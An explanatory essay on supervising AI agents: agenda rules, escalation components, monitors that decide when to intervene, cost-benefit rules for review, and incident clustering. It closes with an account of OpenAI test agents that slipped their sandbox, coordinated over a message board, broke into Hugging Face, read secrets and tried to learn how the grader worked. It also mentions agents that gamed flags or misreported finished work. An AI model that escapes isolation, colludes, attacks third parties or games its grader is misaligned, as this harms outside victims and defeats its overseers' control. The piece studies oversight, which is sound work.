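Under the new agenda, the student who wrote on Wednesday gets one of the reserved slots. If both are gone, the agent can still decline once, but her next request goes to the leader. This last change matters most, because the agent's response now depends on earlier refusals as well as the current message. The agenda still doesn't help a former student who needs a reference by Monday, because the leader hasn't yet anticipated his case. In the week before thesis deadlines, every student may write at once and the leader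 may get all the escalations together, much as Waymo's assistants did during the power cut.

Baum and colleagues divide this work into specification, runtime and inspection. The leader writes the agenda and can test a draft on simulated messages. The agent then acts under the agenda, and she compares what happened with what she wrote. She may make small checks within a day and larger ones when her job changes. Inspection can reveal mistakes, expectations she didn't know she had, choices the agenda left open, and objections from people the agent dealt with.

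They describe the cycle as a spiral because each round refines the agenda further. That seems optimistic. Four new lines a week would add up to about 200 in a year, and some would contradict others. The leader would have to delete rules as well as add them, and remember why she wrote each one.

Writing and revising the agenda is a different skill from answering mail. It is like writing a policy for staff one will rarely meet, and a good researcher may be bad at it. Her employer and her funder can also dictate parts of the agenda.

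### Turning the agenda into software

A written agenda has no effect unless the agent is made to follow it. Baum and colleagues name three ways to do this, which they expect developers to combine. Alignment means shaping the model so that it responds to the reasons in the agenda. Containment means placing limits either inside the agent (internal) or around it (external). To protect a manuscript, a developer could train the model to respect confidentiality, add a component to the agent that rejects forbidden actions before they run, and set the mail server to block any email that would send the file to someone who isn't a co-author.

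The mail server's rule is the most reliable of these because it works even if the model misunderstands the request. Claude Code's deny rules work the same way. But software can enforce "only co-authors" much more easily than "supervising students comes first", which takes judgement in every case. The distant reasons, which are why an agenda is worth writing at all, therefore depend most on the model itself.

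Permissions have to cover actions that affect other people as well as access to files. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) notes that access to a shared calendar doesn't give an agent authority to cancel someone else's meeting. The secretary's calendar account may still allow the cancellation, so the leader or her software provider has to forbid it separately.

Cheng and Cheng propose handling the escalation conditions in a separate oversight component that all of an organisation's agents share. Developers now usually write approval steps into each application, so two agents in the same office may follow different rules. The proposed component answers four questions about each request.

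- **When** does a person need to be involved? The conditions might be high cost, low confidence or a company policy.
- **Who** should it be? The component looks up the role, so a question about a press interview might go to the press office when the leader is away.
- **What** should that person do? She may have to approve or reject the action, supply missing information, or only keep an eye on it.
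- **Where** should the question reach her? An urgent one can go to her phone and a routine one to her email.

When a stranger asks for a manuscript, the secretary agent sends its proposed reply, the relevant facts and the decision criteria to the component. The component either approves, rejects or defers the action, or finds a person to decide. The agent waits for the result before continuing.

The component gives more protection if it looks up facts in the organisation's own systems than if it accepts them from the agent. If the agent has mistaken the stranger for a co-author, a component that relies on the agent's report will approve the mistake, so the component should check the author list itself. Cheng and Cheng describe an architecture but don't report how well it works. A badly written rule in a shared component would also affect every agent that uses it.

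Programmers have begun to write similar advance instructions for coding agents. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, calls them loop specifications. Each one states what starts the work, the goal, how to check the result, when to stop and what to remember between runs. Of the 50 loops Macedo examined from a public catalogue, 18 (36%) include human approval, mainly for actions that destroy something, spend money, affect a live system or reach people outside. People in these loops therefore mostly guard against harm. Software usually checks correctness, since 70% of the loops use tests or fixed rules that software can apply, and only one uses a person as its main check on the result.

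Macedo sorted the loops alone, and the catalogue isn't a random sample, so the 36% describes only that collection. The figure also reflects what programmers wrote down, not whether the approvals prevented anything. The secretary agent would be harder to supervise this way. Almost everything it does reaches people outside, so requiring approval for every external action would make the leader review most of her mail again. No software test exists for whether a refusal was tactful or fair, either. Her agenda has to separate risky messages from harmless ones by what they contain and who receives them.

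### Checking before and after the action

Someone still has to check the secretary's work, even though the leader no longer checks each message. Shi and DiFranzo call this the reduced-supervision paradox: an agent becomes more useful as people watch it less, but more then depends on the permissions, records and repair procedures that replace their attention. Before the secretary acts, someone has to decide what it may do and which actions need confirmation. While it acts, the software has to record enough for people to spot trouble and give them a way to stop the secretary. Afterwards, someone has to check the results, repair any damage and deal with complaints.

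Published descriptions of agents cover these tasks unevenly. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents, 46 of them research papers, and found that 37 clearly described how the system monitors or records what the agent does. Only 6 clearly described a check before a consequential action, 4 described a checker independent of the agent, 2 explained how to undo or repair an action's effects, and 1 described how people could challenge a decision. One person classified the documents, and companies may have controls they don't publish, so these figures don't show how common or effective the controls are.

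They do suggest that it is easier to find out what an agent did than who could have stopped it. With a complete record of Wednesday's mail, the leader can see on Friday exactly when the manuscript was sent, but the record won't help get it back. Shi and DiFranzo recommend stronger checks before actions that are harder to repair. Holding sensitive emails for ten minutes before sending them would give the leader or a second program a chance to stop one, and the delay would be harmless in most correspondence.

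The student has a different problem, because she never agreed to deal with an agent and can't see its records. She may assume that the leader turned her down personally. Shi and DiFranzo want people in her position to be able to identify the action that affected them and find someone to review it. Each automatic refusal could carry a reference number and an address for objections. Objections would also give the leader information that doesn't depend on her weekly review. Keeping every message for years would be excessive, since the records contain other people's private correspondence.

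### Four kinds of failure

Baum and colleagues classify failures by the stage at which they occur: specification, translation, compliance or inspection. A failure at any of these stages can produce the same refusal to the same student.

| Failure | What happened | Who has to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | The leader's agenda didn't mention students | The leader |
| Translation | The agenda put students first, but the software reduced this to a list of keywords that her message didn't contain | The provider |
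| Compliance | The instruction reached the agent intact, and the agent declined anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | Earlier refusals were in the record, but the leader didn't read it, or the record was unreadable | The leader if she didn't read it, the provider if she couldn't |

Each failure needs a different remedy. Adding another sentence about students won't help if the software can't represent the first one. To tell the failures apart, the leader needs the agenda as she wrote it, the version the agent received and a record of what the agent did. With only the student's complaint, she would probably rewrite the agenda, since that is the part she can change.

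### Answerable without being at fault

A confidential draft can get out through an exchange that nobody could have foreseen, even though the agenda was reasonable, the software followed it and the leader reviewed the record. On many accounts of responsibility, no one is responsible in such a case, and critics of autonomous systems worry about this "responsibility gap". Baum and colleagues argue that the leader is still answerable. They call this strict moral answerability, by analogy with strict liability in law, which doesn't depend on intention or negligence.

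Being answerable means owing an explanation to the people entitled to one, such as the collaborator whose draft leaked. The leader can be answerable without being to blame. She can justify what happened by showing that the agenda was right, or excuse it by admitting that the agenda had a gap but showing that she couldn't reasonably have known about it. She can also reply that the harm fell outside her responsibilities or that the agent didn't cause it. If none of these is true, she can apologise, and she may deserve blame.

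The philosopher David Shoemaker has objected that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. Nobody has that opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Maximilian Kiener, one of the four authors, replies that the leader had an earlier opportunity to respond to the reasons for protecting confidential work, when she wrote the agenda. She couldn't have foreseen this particular leak, but she knew that leaks happen and could take precautions against them.

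This seems to conflict with the view of Sterz and colleagues that a supervisor who couldn't have prevented a harm isn't morally responsible for it. The two views are compatible if the leader owes an explanation but doesn't deserve blame. That makes the claim weaker but easier to accept. The collaborator gets an explanation, but Baum and colleagues leave open whether he gets any compensation.

They also hold that one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. If the software had a fault as well, the leader and the provider would each owe a full answer. In practice, each may try to send the collaborator to the other, so someone has to decide who answers first. The account covers a single person supervising her own agents. It doesn't yet cover several supervisors sharing an agent or a company acting as the supervisor, so it leaves out much of the commercial use of agents.

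### Moral luck and the illusion of control

Two leaders could write the same agenda with the same care, and only one of them might receive a message it doesn't cover. It seems unfair to count her bad luck as negligence. Baum and colleagues reply that both leaders are answerable for what their agents do, whatever happens. Luck affects only what kind of answer the unlucky leader has to give, and she can still be excused if she couldn't reasonably have foreseen the gap. They add that accepting some luck is part of having any role.

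The reply protects her in principle, but a gap in the rules looks much more obvious after it has caused harm, so people may blame her for missing something nobody would have noticed beforehand. A dated note of why she chose each rule and what she considered at the time would give her some defence.

Another objection is that the arrangement could create an illusion of control. An organisation can write an impressive agenda, hold a review every Friday and keep all the minutes while the agent carries on as before. Baum and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out, but argue that their requirements make it easier to detect. A real agenda includes reasons, a real inspection covers patterns across many actions, and the leader remains answerable even if she completed all the paperwork.

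Someone still has to check that the agenda controls the agent, and a busy organisation may prefer not to. The tracking test described earlier is a more direct check than reading the paperwork. A colleague could send a few messages that should trigger escalation, then change a rule and send similar messages again. If the leader never hears about the first batch, or the agent handles the second batch the same way, the agenda isn't controlling the agent.

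Baum and colleagues argue that advance rules are compatible with the European Union's legal duty of human oversight, but they report no test of their proposal. They list as open questions how people write agendas in practice, which tools preserve reasons and which reduce them to flat lists of rules, and how much material someone can inspect before her attention fails. They also suspect that current agents don't meet their requirements, citing a study in which agents reported tasks as complete when they weren't. They think people should postpone using high-risk agents until the requirements can be met.

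Escalation may also work less well than the leader hopes, since Yan's participants approved nearly half of the overreach a model escalated to them. The agent escalated the physicist's interview to the leader because it recognised a conflict, but the leader still had to read the message properly before answering.

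## An experiment on when to interrupt an agent

The secretary agent asked about the physicist's interview because the leader's agenda told it to ask when two parts conflict. Another common approach is to estimate how likely an agent is to fail and bring in help when the estimate crosses a threshold. Researchers tested this in 2026 by replaying agents' work up to the same point, then continuing from there with and without help. They found the chance of failure is a poor guide to whether help will work.

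### The threshold rule

In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) give an agent a small, cheap language model and a large, expensive one. The small model proposes each action. Software then calculates the small model's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigned to the words it produced. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the large model chooses the action instead. The researchers used 100 practice tasks to set the threshold so that the agent would call the large model about five times per task.

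Piatrashyn and colleagues tested the agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household where it reads descriptions of rooms and types commands to do chores, such as heating food and putting it on a table. With one pair of models, the small model alone completed 68.3% of 400 tasks and the large model alone completed 79.3%. Together they completed 79.0% for $15, compared with $52 for the large model alone. The researchers found that using the large model for about 15% of steps could match the performance of using it for every step.

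But when the agent called the large model at random steps, it completed 76.0% of tasks. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the large model's help, and using the uncertainty score to time the calls added only about three percentage points. That difference could be due to chance, although using the score led to better results than random calls with every pair of models tested. In ALFWorld, many of the calls came late in a task, because the small model grew more uncertain the further it went down a wrong path.

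A designer who knows the costs can calculate the threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the rule for an agent that can either act or ask a person. If asking costs *c* and a mistake costs *L*, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − *c*/*L*. If the person's time costs $5 and a mistake costs $50, the threshold is 90%.

This assumes the person is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for a helper who is right with probability *q*, which lowers the threshold at the end of a task to *q* − *c*/*L*. In the same example, the agent should ask below 85% if the helper is right 95% of the time, but only below 50% if the helper is right 60% of the time. However, a single *q* doesn't account for a helper who may be very useful in one situation and useless in another.

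### Two payments with the same chance of failure

Suppose the invoice agent gets stuck on two payments and has an 80% chance of failing at each. One supplier has changed its name, so the agent can't find the purchase order. The bookkeeper knows the new name and can probably fix this in a minute. The other supplier has closed its bank account, and nobody can pay that supplier unless it sends new details today. If the agent asks for help based only on its chance of failure, it will send the bookkeeper both payments or neither.

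Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that the decision should depend on what would change if someone intervened. For an agent in state *s*, the intervention value is

*V*(*s*) = expected utility of intervening − expected utility of continuing,

where utility is the value of the outcome minus any costs, including the cost of the intervention. In their main experiment, a success was worth 1, a failure −1 and giving up 0, and an intervention cost 0.05. The table applies these values to the two payments, leaving out a small charge for each step. It assumes that the bookkeeper would succeed 90% of the time with the changed name, but only 20% of the time with the closed account, the same as the agent.

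| | Changed name | Closed account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent continues | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Bookkeeper intervenes | 0.75 | −0.65 |
| Intervention value | 1.35 | −0.05 |
| Best choice | Intervene | Give up for today |

### Replaying the same moment

An ordinary record of an agent's work can't reveal the intervention value, because it shows only what happened after the choice someone actually made. Zhang and colleagues therefore used environments they could replay.

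1. They let an agent work on a task and recorded each step.
2. They chose a moment and replayed the steps up to it, checking that everything matched the original run.
3. From there, they ran the task once with the agent continuing and once with an expert taking over. Giving up counted as zero.
4. They compared the results with what a monitor would have chosen from the information available at that moment.

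In ALFWorld, the expert was a planning program built into the simulation. Regret measured how bad the monitor's choice was, as the utility of the best option minus the utility of the one the monitor chose. If taking over would have been worth 0.95 but the monitor let the agent continue and the result was worth −1, the regret was 1.95.

The researchers then trained monitors that differed only in what they learned to predict. Each monitor used the same learning method, the same procedure for choosing thresholds, and the same 26 facts about the situation, such as the number of steps taken and the agent's stated confidence. The exception was the monitor that predicted two utilities, which needed a different rule to combine them.

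| What the monitor learned to predict | Average regret |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the agent would fail if it continued | 0.513 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 |
| Intervention value | 0.152 |
| Whether the intervention would succeed | 0.124 |
| Utility of intervening | 0.094 |
| Utility of continuing and of intervening, separately | 0.069 |

Changing the target from failure to the utility of intervening cut regret from 0.513 to 0.094. Predicting the intervention value itself did slightly worse, probably because the monitor could also give up. An intervention value near zero can mean that the agent and the expert would both succeed or that both would fail, and giving up makes sense only if both would fail.

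In a further test at moments spread through each task, regret fell to 0.098, from 0.295 for the monitor that predicted failure. That monitor did no better than intervening at every one of these moments, which gave a regret of 0.263.

Better calibration didn't reduce regret. A score is calibrated if, for example, events it rates at 80% happen 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the agent's stated confidence until its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. (They pooled the data differently for this test, so the regret figure isn't comparable with the table.) The adjustment changed the scores but not the order of the cases, so a threshold could only separate them in the same ways as before. Among cases with a predicted chance of failure above 0.7, the best choice was to intervene in 46% and to give up in 48%, and the score didn't distinguish between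 these two groups.

Calibration still matters when someone calculates a confidence threshold from costs. An agent that should ask when its confidence is below 90% will ask too rarely if it reports 95% confidence when it is right only 60% of the time.

### Fewer handoffs and more successes

The replays used an expert built into the simulation. For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues gave the agents 300 new tasks and used GPT-5.4, a stronger model from OpenAI, as the helper. After each step, a monitor could let the agent continue, hand the rest of the task to GPT-5.4 or give up.

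| Policy | Tasks handed off | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always continue | 0% | 24% |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% |
| Hand off based on the chance of failure | 48% | 37% |
| Hand off based on learned outcomes of each option | 35% | 45% |

With the monitor trained on the outcomes of interventions, the agents completed 135 tasks instead of 112, with 105 handoffs instead of 144. This monitor also did better than handing off every task, presumably because the small agent could finish some tasks that GPT-5.4 would have failed.

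But the small agents were weak. The better monitor earned an average utility of 0.020, compared with −0.010 for giving up after the first step of every task. The experiment is good evidence that one way of choosing interventions beats another, but it doesn't show that these agents were worth using. Zhang and colleagues also can't say how much of the gain came from choosing better handoffs and how much from giving up at better times.

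Help in these tests came from the simulation's planner, a stronger model or, in some cases, the same model checking its own answer, but never from a person. A person may be slower, and may approve a bad action without reading it. A monitor's usefulness also depends on how capable the helper is. When the researchers stopped the expert after two or three steps, monitors that predicted only the result of intervening were no longer better than those that predicted failure, but the monitor that predicted utility both with and without intervention still was. A company would therefore need to train its monitor on what its own reviewers achieve, using cases where they stepped in and cases where they didn't.

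The gains were also small on two tests of reasoning, where the model checked its own answer. Regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394 on school mathematics problems and from 0.436 to 0.417 on questions that combine facts from several articles. The second difference could be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's check with one that always gave the right answer, the gain on the mathematics problems more than quadrupled. This suggests that interrupting the model had gained little because its own check rarely made much difference.

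### Interruptions that make things worse

An interruption can also spoil work that was going well. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured this with about 82,000 replays of 1,864 runs. They interrupted each run at every step before the last, using four kinds of help, such as a critic's comments or an action from a stronger model.

In tasks where agents wrote code to operate simulated apps, interrupting a successful run at a random step lowered the completion rate, whatever kind of help the agent received. The average drop was as much as 14 percentage points for one agent and 32 for the other. Some of this drop would happen without any interruption, because an agent that succeeds once may fail on a second attempt.

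Uncertainty predicted moderately well which runs would fail, but no measure of it reliably showed where to intervene. The step with the first obvious mistake wasn't the best place either. In runs that could still succeed, that mistake usually came in the last third of the run, while help worked best in the middle. A supervisor who waits for a clear error may therefore step in too late.

Li and colleagues trained a monitor on the measured effects of help and gave it a "harm budget", a limit on the share of successful runs it could interrupt. The monitor improved results in all 12 combinations of task, agent and timing, by an average of 7.8 percentage points. Removing the limit reduced the gain in nine of them.

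Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention*. Feedback from a critic model made agents worse when they usually succeeded, and improved them by only about one to three points when they usually failed. A hypothetical example shows why. If an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 tasks, and interrupting it rescues 20% of the failures but ruins 5% of the successes, the interruptions save two tasks and lose 4.5.

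These results are about feedback that changes what an agent does next. A review that only approves or blocks a payment is less likely to confuse the agent, although it still causes a delay. Vasudev and colleagues found that a small pilot could predict whether interruptions would help, so running one is a sensible precaution with human reviewers too.

### When a review is worth its cost

All of these experiments scored the agent only on how well it did its task. An invoice agent that used the finance director's password to pay the right supplier would get full marks, and a monitor trained on those marks would not learn to interrupt it. The calculation of when to interrupt has to include harm if the monitor is to supervise risk as well as correctness.

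Suppose an action has a probability *p* of being harmful and would then cause a loss *L*. A review catches a harmful action with probability *d* and costs *c*, including any delay and any harmless actions that the reviewer blocks by mistake. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*, the risk of the action. With a review, it is *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, plus the cost *c*. The review is worthwhile if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

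This is the intervention value again, with avoided harm as the benefit. The rule in *Act or Escalate?* is the special case in which the reviewer catches every harmful action (*d* = 1). The table gives an example with invented numbers, in which a review costs $5 and catches half of the harmful actions.

| | Reorder office supplies | Change the payroll system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of harm, *p* | 10% | 0.1% |
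| Loss, *L* | $50 | $1 million |
| Expected loss avoided, *p* × *d* × *L* | $2.50 | $500 |
| Review for $5? | No | Yes |

A rule that required human review of every action with more than a 5% chance of causing harm would get both decisions wrong. A person would review the office supplies but not the payroll change, which has only a 0.1% chance of causing harm.

The payroll result doesn't depend on a very good reviewer. At the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's testers, the review would still avoid an expected loss of $136. For the office supplies, even a perfect reviewer would only break even. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as more cases arrive. A review of the office supplies may therefore cost more than $5 if it leaves the reviewer less alert for the payroll change.

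### Losses that the simple calculation misses

The loss should be what remains after any repair. If a company can recover nine out of ten mistaken payments of $50,000, the average loss is about $5,000, plus the cost of recovery. Once a payment has settled and can't be recovered, the loss is the full $50,000. This supports Shi and DiFranzo's advice to check more strictly before actions that are harder to repair.

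The loss should also include harm to people outside the company. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending a customer list to the wrong address, which would cost the company $2,000 and its customers $100,000 between them. If the company counts only its own loss, a review that catches half of such mistakes avoids an expected loss of $1, so the company skips the $5 review. Counting the customers' loss raises the figure to $51, which justifies the review. The company has an incentive to use the lower figure because it pays for the review and the customers bear most of the harm. Some harms, such as an injury, are also hard to express in money, and people affected by an agent may reasonably object to having their injury outweighed by the cost of a review.

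Small losses can also add up. The overpayments spread across a thousand invoices are only $3 each, so no single one justifies a $5 review, but together they cost $3,000. The bookkeeper should review the payments as a group, for example by comparing the month's total with the purchase orders. If this check costs $50 and has a 50% chance of exposing the pattern while the money is still recoverable, it avoids an expected loss of $1,500.

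Small risks also add up over many actions. If each action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing harm and the actions are independent, an agent that takes 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

Errors may also spread when later actions build on earlier ones that nobody checked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) represents this with a simple model. If the agent takes a share *a* of its actions without review, the expected cost per action is

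(1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + *βa*),

where *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action and *β* measures how strongly errors spread. If they don't spread and *h* is a third of the review cost, reviewing nothing is cheapest. With the amount of spreading assumed in the paper's example, it is cheapest to review about a fifth of the actions. The model treats all actions alike, so it doesn't say which fifth to review, and nobody has measured *β* for a typical office agent. It does show why a review that isn't worthwhile for one isolated action may be worthwhile in a long chain.

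### Why designers use fixed prohibitions

The calculation is least reliable for rare disasters, where it matters most, because nobody has seen enough of them to know how likely they are. The break-even chance of harm for the payroll review is one in 100,000. To be 95% confident that the true chance is lower, the company would need about 300,000 payroll changes without any harm. At 100 changes a day, that would take more than eight years, and the company would probably replace the underlying model several times before then.

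The agent's own estimate of risk is unlikely to be precise enough. When Li and colleagues asked one of their agents how confident it was, it reported complete confidence at 86% of its steps. To be useful, the estimate would have to distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-100,000 risk, which few people can do reliably.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. Suppose a harmful action normally costs $1 million, but one in 1,000 such actions costs $1 billion. These extreme cases double the average loss to about $2 million, yet a company that studied 100 past incidents would have a 90% chance of finding none of them.

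Designers therefore often use fixed rules for severe harms. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval system in which software first blocks forbidden actions, then approves those on a list of low-risk actions, and sends everything else to a person. The system sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines fixed rules with an estimate: the agent asks a person if its confidence is low, if the action is irreversible, or if the action costs more than a set amount. Any one of these conditions is enough, so the agent asks about an irreversible action even when its confidence is high.

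Forbidding an action also means losing the agent's help with it, but this loss is usually easier to estimate than the risk. If staff need to delete a live database twice a year and it takes them 20 minutes each time, forbidding the agent to do it leaves them with 40 minutes of work a year, which is worth it to avoid losing the company's records. But forbidding the secretary agent to email anyone outside the university would make it almost useless, so its narrower rule about manuscripts makes more sense.

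Broad rules block harmless work, while very detailed ones are hard to maintain. A rule about single actions can also miss their combined effect. An agent that may spend up to $5,000 at a time can spend $49,000 in ten payments of $4,900, so the company needs a limit on the daily total too.

A company can use these methods together. It can prohibit actions that people rarely need and whose worst outcome is unacceptable, require approval for irreversible actions that it does need, and use estimates to decide which of the remaining actions to review. The estimates are most useful for this last group, where mistakes happen often enough to measure and do little enough harm that the company can learn from them.

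### Do earlier incidents predict later ones?

The 63% figure was calculated by assuming that harmful actions are independent. But a coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing results of that edit may lead it to another mistake. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) examined whether one incident predicts more.

They used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Its simplest form is

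rate(*t*) = *μ* + the sum of *αe*^(−*β*(*t* − *tᵢ*)) over all earlier incidents,

where *μ* is the normal rate, *tᵢ* is the time of an earlier incident, *α* is how much an incident raises the rate and *β* is how quickly the effect fades. (This *β* has no connection with the one above.) In an invented example, an agent normally has 0.1 incidents an hour, and each incident adds 0.5 to the rate, an effect that halves every hour. The rate jumps to 0.6 after an incident and falls to about 0.16 three hours later.

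Yan and colleagues tested more flexible versions of this model on two sets of records, one of which came from coding agents working on five software projects. In one session, an agent tried to read a file from the wrong location and, three minutes later, wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. The researchers fitted the model to 85 sessions and tested it on 78 others, which contained 52 incidents. The model predicted the timing of incidents better than one that ignored earlier incidents. Its log likelihood, a measure of how well a model predicts the data, was higher by 10.0 (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), which is equivalent to an average of 21% higher likelihood per incident.

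The other set contained 950 runs by 12 models on tasks with conflicting goals. Of 9,017 decisions, 270 led to a technical failure, such as a command missing a required part. The history of failures improved the predictions here too.

The evidence is still thin. Only 23 of the 52 incidents in the coding sessions followed an earlier one in the same session, and the researchers had explored these data before choosing the larger test set. On their earlier, smaller test set, the improvement in predicting timing could have been due to chance. They call the results exploratory. The incidents were mistakes in the work, most of them presumably harmless, so the data don't show whether one harmful action predicts another.

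Incidents may cluster because one error causes the next, or because some tasks are hard. Either way, a recent incident is a reason to watch more closely. But correcting the first error prevents later ones only if it causes them. If the task is too hard for the agent, the supervisor should take it over or give it to someone else.

### When to give control back

Yan and colleagues then built a model of when a supervisor should take control and return it. The model has two modes of work. In the first, the agent works alone at low cost. In the second, a person directs the work with the AI's help and decides how carefully to check it, which costs more but makes one incident less likely to lead to another. Switching modes also has a cost. They trained a learning program on simulated projects to search for the policy with the best overall result.

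The policy it learned became more likely to give the person control after a burst of incidents. While the person was in control and nothing went wrong, checking decreased and the policy became more likely to return control to the AI. In the simulation, this policy did better than leaving either the AI or the person in charge throughout.

The amount of human control varied greatly with the assumptions. In projects that started with the AI in control, the person was in charge 46% of the time under the standard settings. This fell to 1% when the tendency of incidents to trigger others was half as strong, and rose to 74% when it was one and a half times as strong. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 25% below the standard level to 25% above it reduced the person's share from 76% to 14% and increased the average number of incidents from 5.1 to 6.2. When the switching cost was high, the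 policy tended to stay in whichever mode it had started in. If a company makes handoffs slow and awkward, its supervisors may likewise leave an agent running too long, or keep control long after the danger has passed.

No real person or agent took part in the control experiment. In the model, the supervisor learns of every incident immediately, her checking works, and it doesn't tire her. A company therefore can't use the model's numbers to decide how many hours to wait before restoring autonomy, but the general pattern of increasing supervision after incidents and relaxing it gradually is reasonable.

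A period without errors may also be misleading. If the bookkeeper reviews every payment before it goes out for a week after the agent pays an invoice twice, a week without double payments may only show that she stopped them. She should look at what the agent proposed as well as what it paid, and find out why it made the first mistake. If the agent is still working from a false record that the first payment failed, waiting won't help, but correcting the record might. She could then let it make small payments alone before restoring the old limit.

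Yan and colleagues say that restricting permissions and separating systems should still come first, with adaptive supervision for the decisions that remain. Their model controls only how likely a switch is at each moment, so the person may take over some time after the policy calls for it. They note that a critical incident may need an immediate override, which their model doesn't include.

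## OpenAI's agents and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff could have made such an override on June 27, 2026. A monitoring tool had picked up suspicious scanning inside the company's research network, and responders traced it to AI agents taking a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Between July 11 and July 13, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

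### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves that it got in. Agents were told they would fail if they used any other method. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests to measure the most its models could do. It relied on a sandbox to isolate each agent from the internet and the other agents.

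Many of the tasks had no solution. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents rarely gave up on these tasks, and some used a service that supplied software packages as a message board. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there.

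OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in early July. About 1,200 used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems and copied private data and source code.

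OpenAI's automated grader checked only whether an agent submitted the right flag, not how the agent obtained it. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents worked out how to generate flags without attacking the program, so they could have earned a perfect score without doing the task. The grader was therefore a poor measure of correctness, and it didn't measure harm.

### What the supervisors saw and decided

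| Date | What people saw | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders in charge of incident response are still unaware of the message board in early July |
| June 27 | An alert about network scanning leads responders to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advise that the test doesn't need to stop |
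| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI takes the service offline and rebuilds it |
| July 7 | The service is working again | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 13 | Hugging Face sees an intruder in its systems | Hugging Face cuts off the intruder's access |
| July 17 | OpenAI has learned of the attack from Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its own data |
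| July 19 | An alert shows unusual account activity on OpenAI's own network | OpenAI begins stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, makes the connection and blocks the test entirely |

The decision on June 27 is the hardest to defend. The responders knew that agents were communicating through a message board and using the package service to reach other parts of the network. They had much of the epistemic access they needed, in the terms of Sterz and colleagues, and could at least have recommended stopping the test. They seem to have lacked a rule that made communication between supposedly isolated agents a reason to stop, even before anything broke. OpenAI is now writing such rules.

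On July 5, OpenAI treated the agents' activity mainly as a security fault in one service. It closed the weakness they had used, reported it to the service's developer and resumed testing two days later. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8 and set up a new message board the same day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs. METR's investigation didn't cover the company's response, so the account of who saw what comes mainly from OpenAI.

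OpenAI's responders began shutting down the tests at 17:37 UTC on July 19, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's own cloud services. At 17:34, agents also solved a hacking task they had been given, so a supervisor who looked only at the scores would have seen a success.

OpenAI had no quick way to halt every test of a given type across the company, and it is now building one. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with the internal model's family, but on July 29 it shut down another version it had found still running.

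At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the attacking agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators that METR identified. This was a day before Hugging Face locked out the rest. Nobody has explained why the agents stopped, but METR thinks an outside process probably killed them. If so, the biggest interruption to the attack came from something at OpenAI that had nothing to do with supervision.

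### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for answers to their tasks, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the grader worked. They already had the flags, but after reading the research paper about ExploitGym they believed that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They hoped to find clues about the grader at Hugging Face. Since OpenAI's grader made no such check, the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

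METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the grader and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' work. METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and the two motives often overlapped. With either motive, the agents were trying to get a good score, and the harm to Hugging Face was a side effect.

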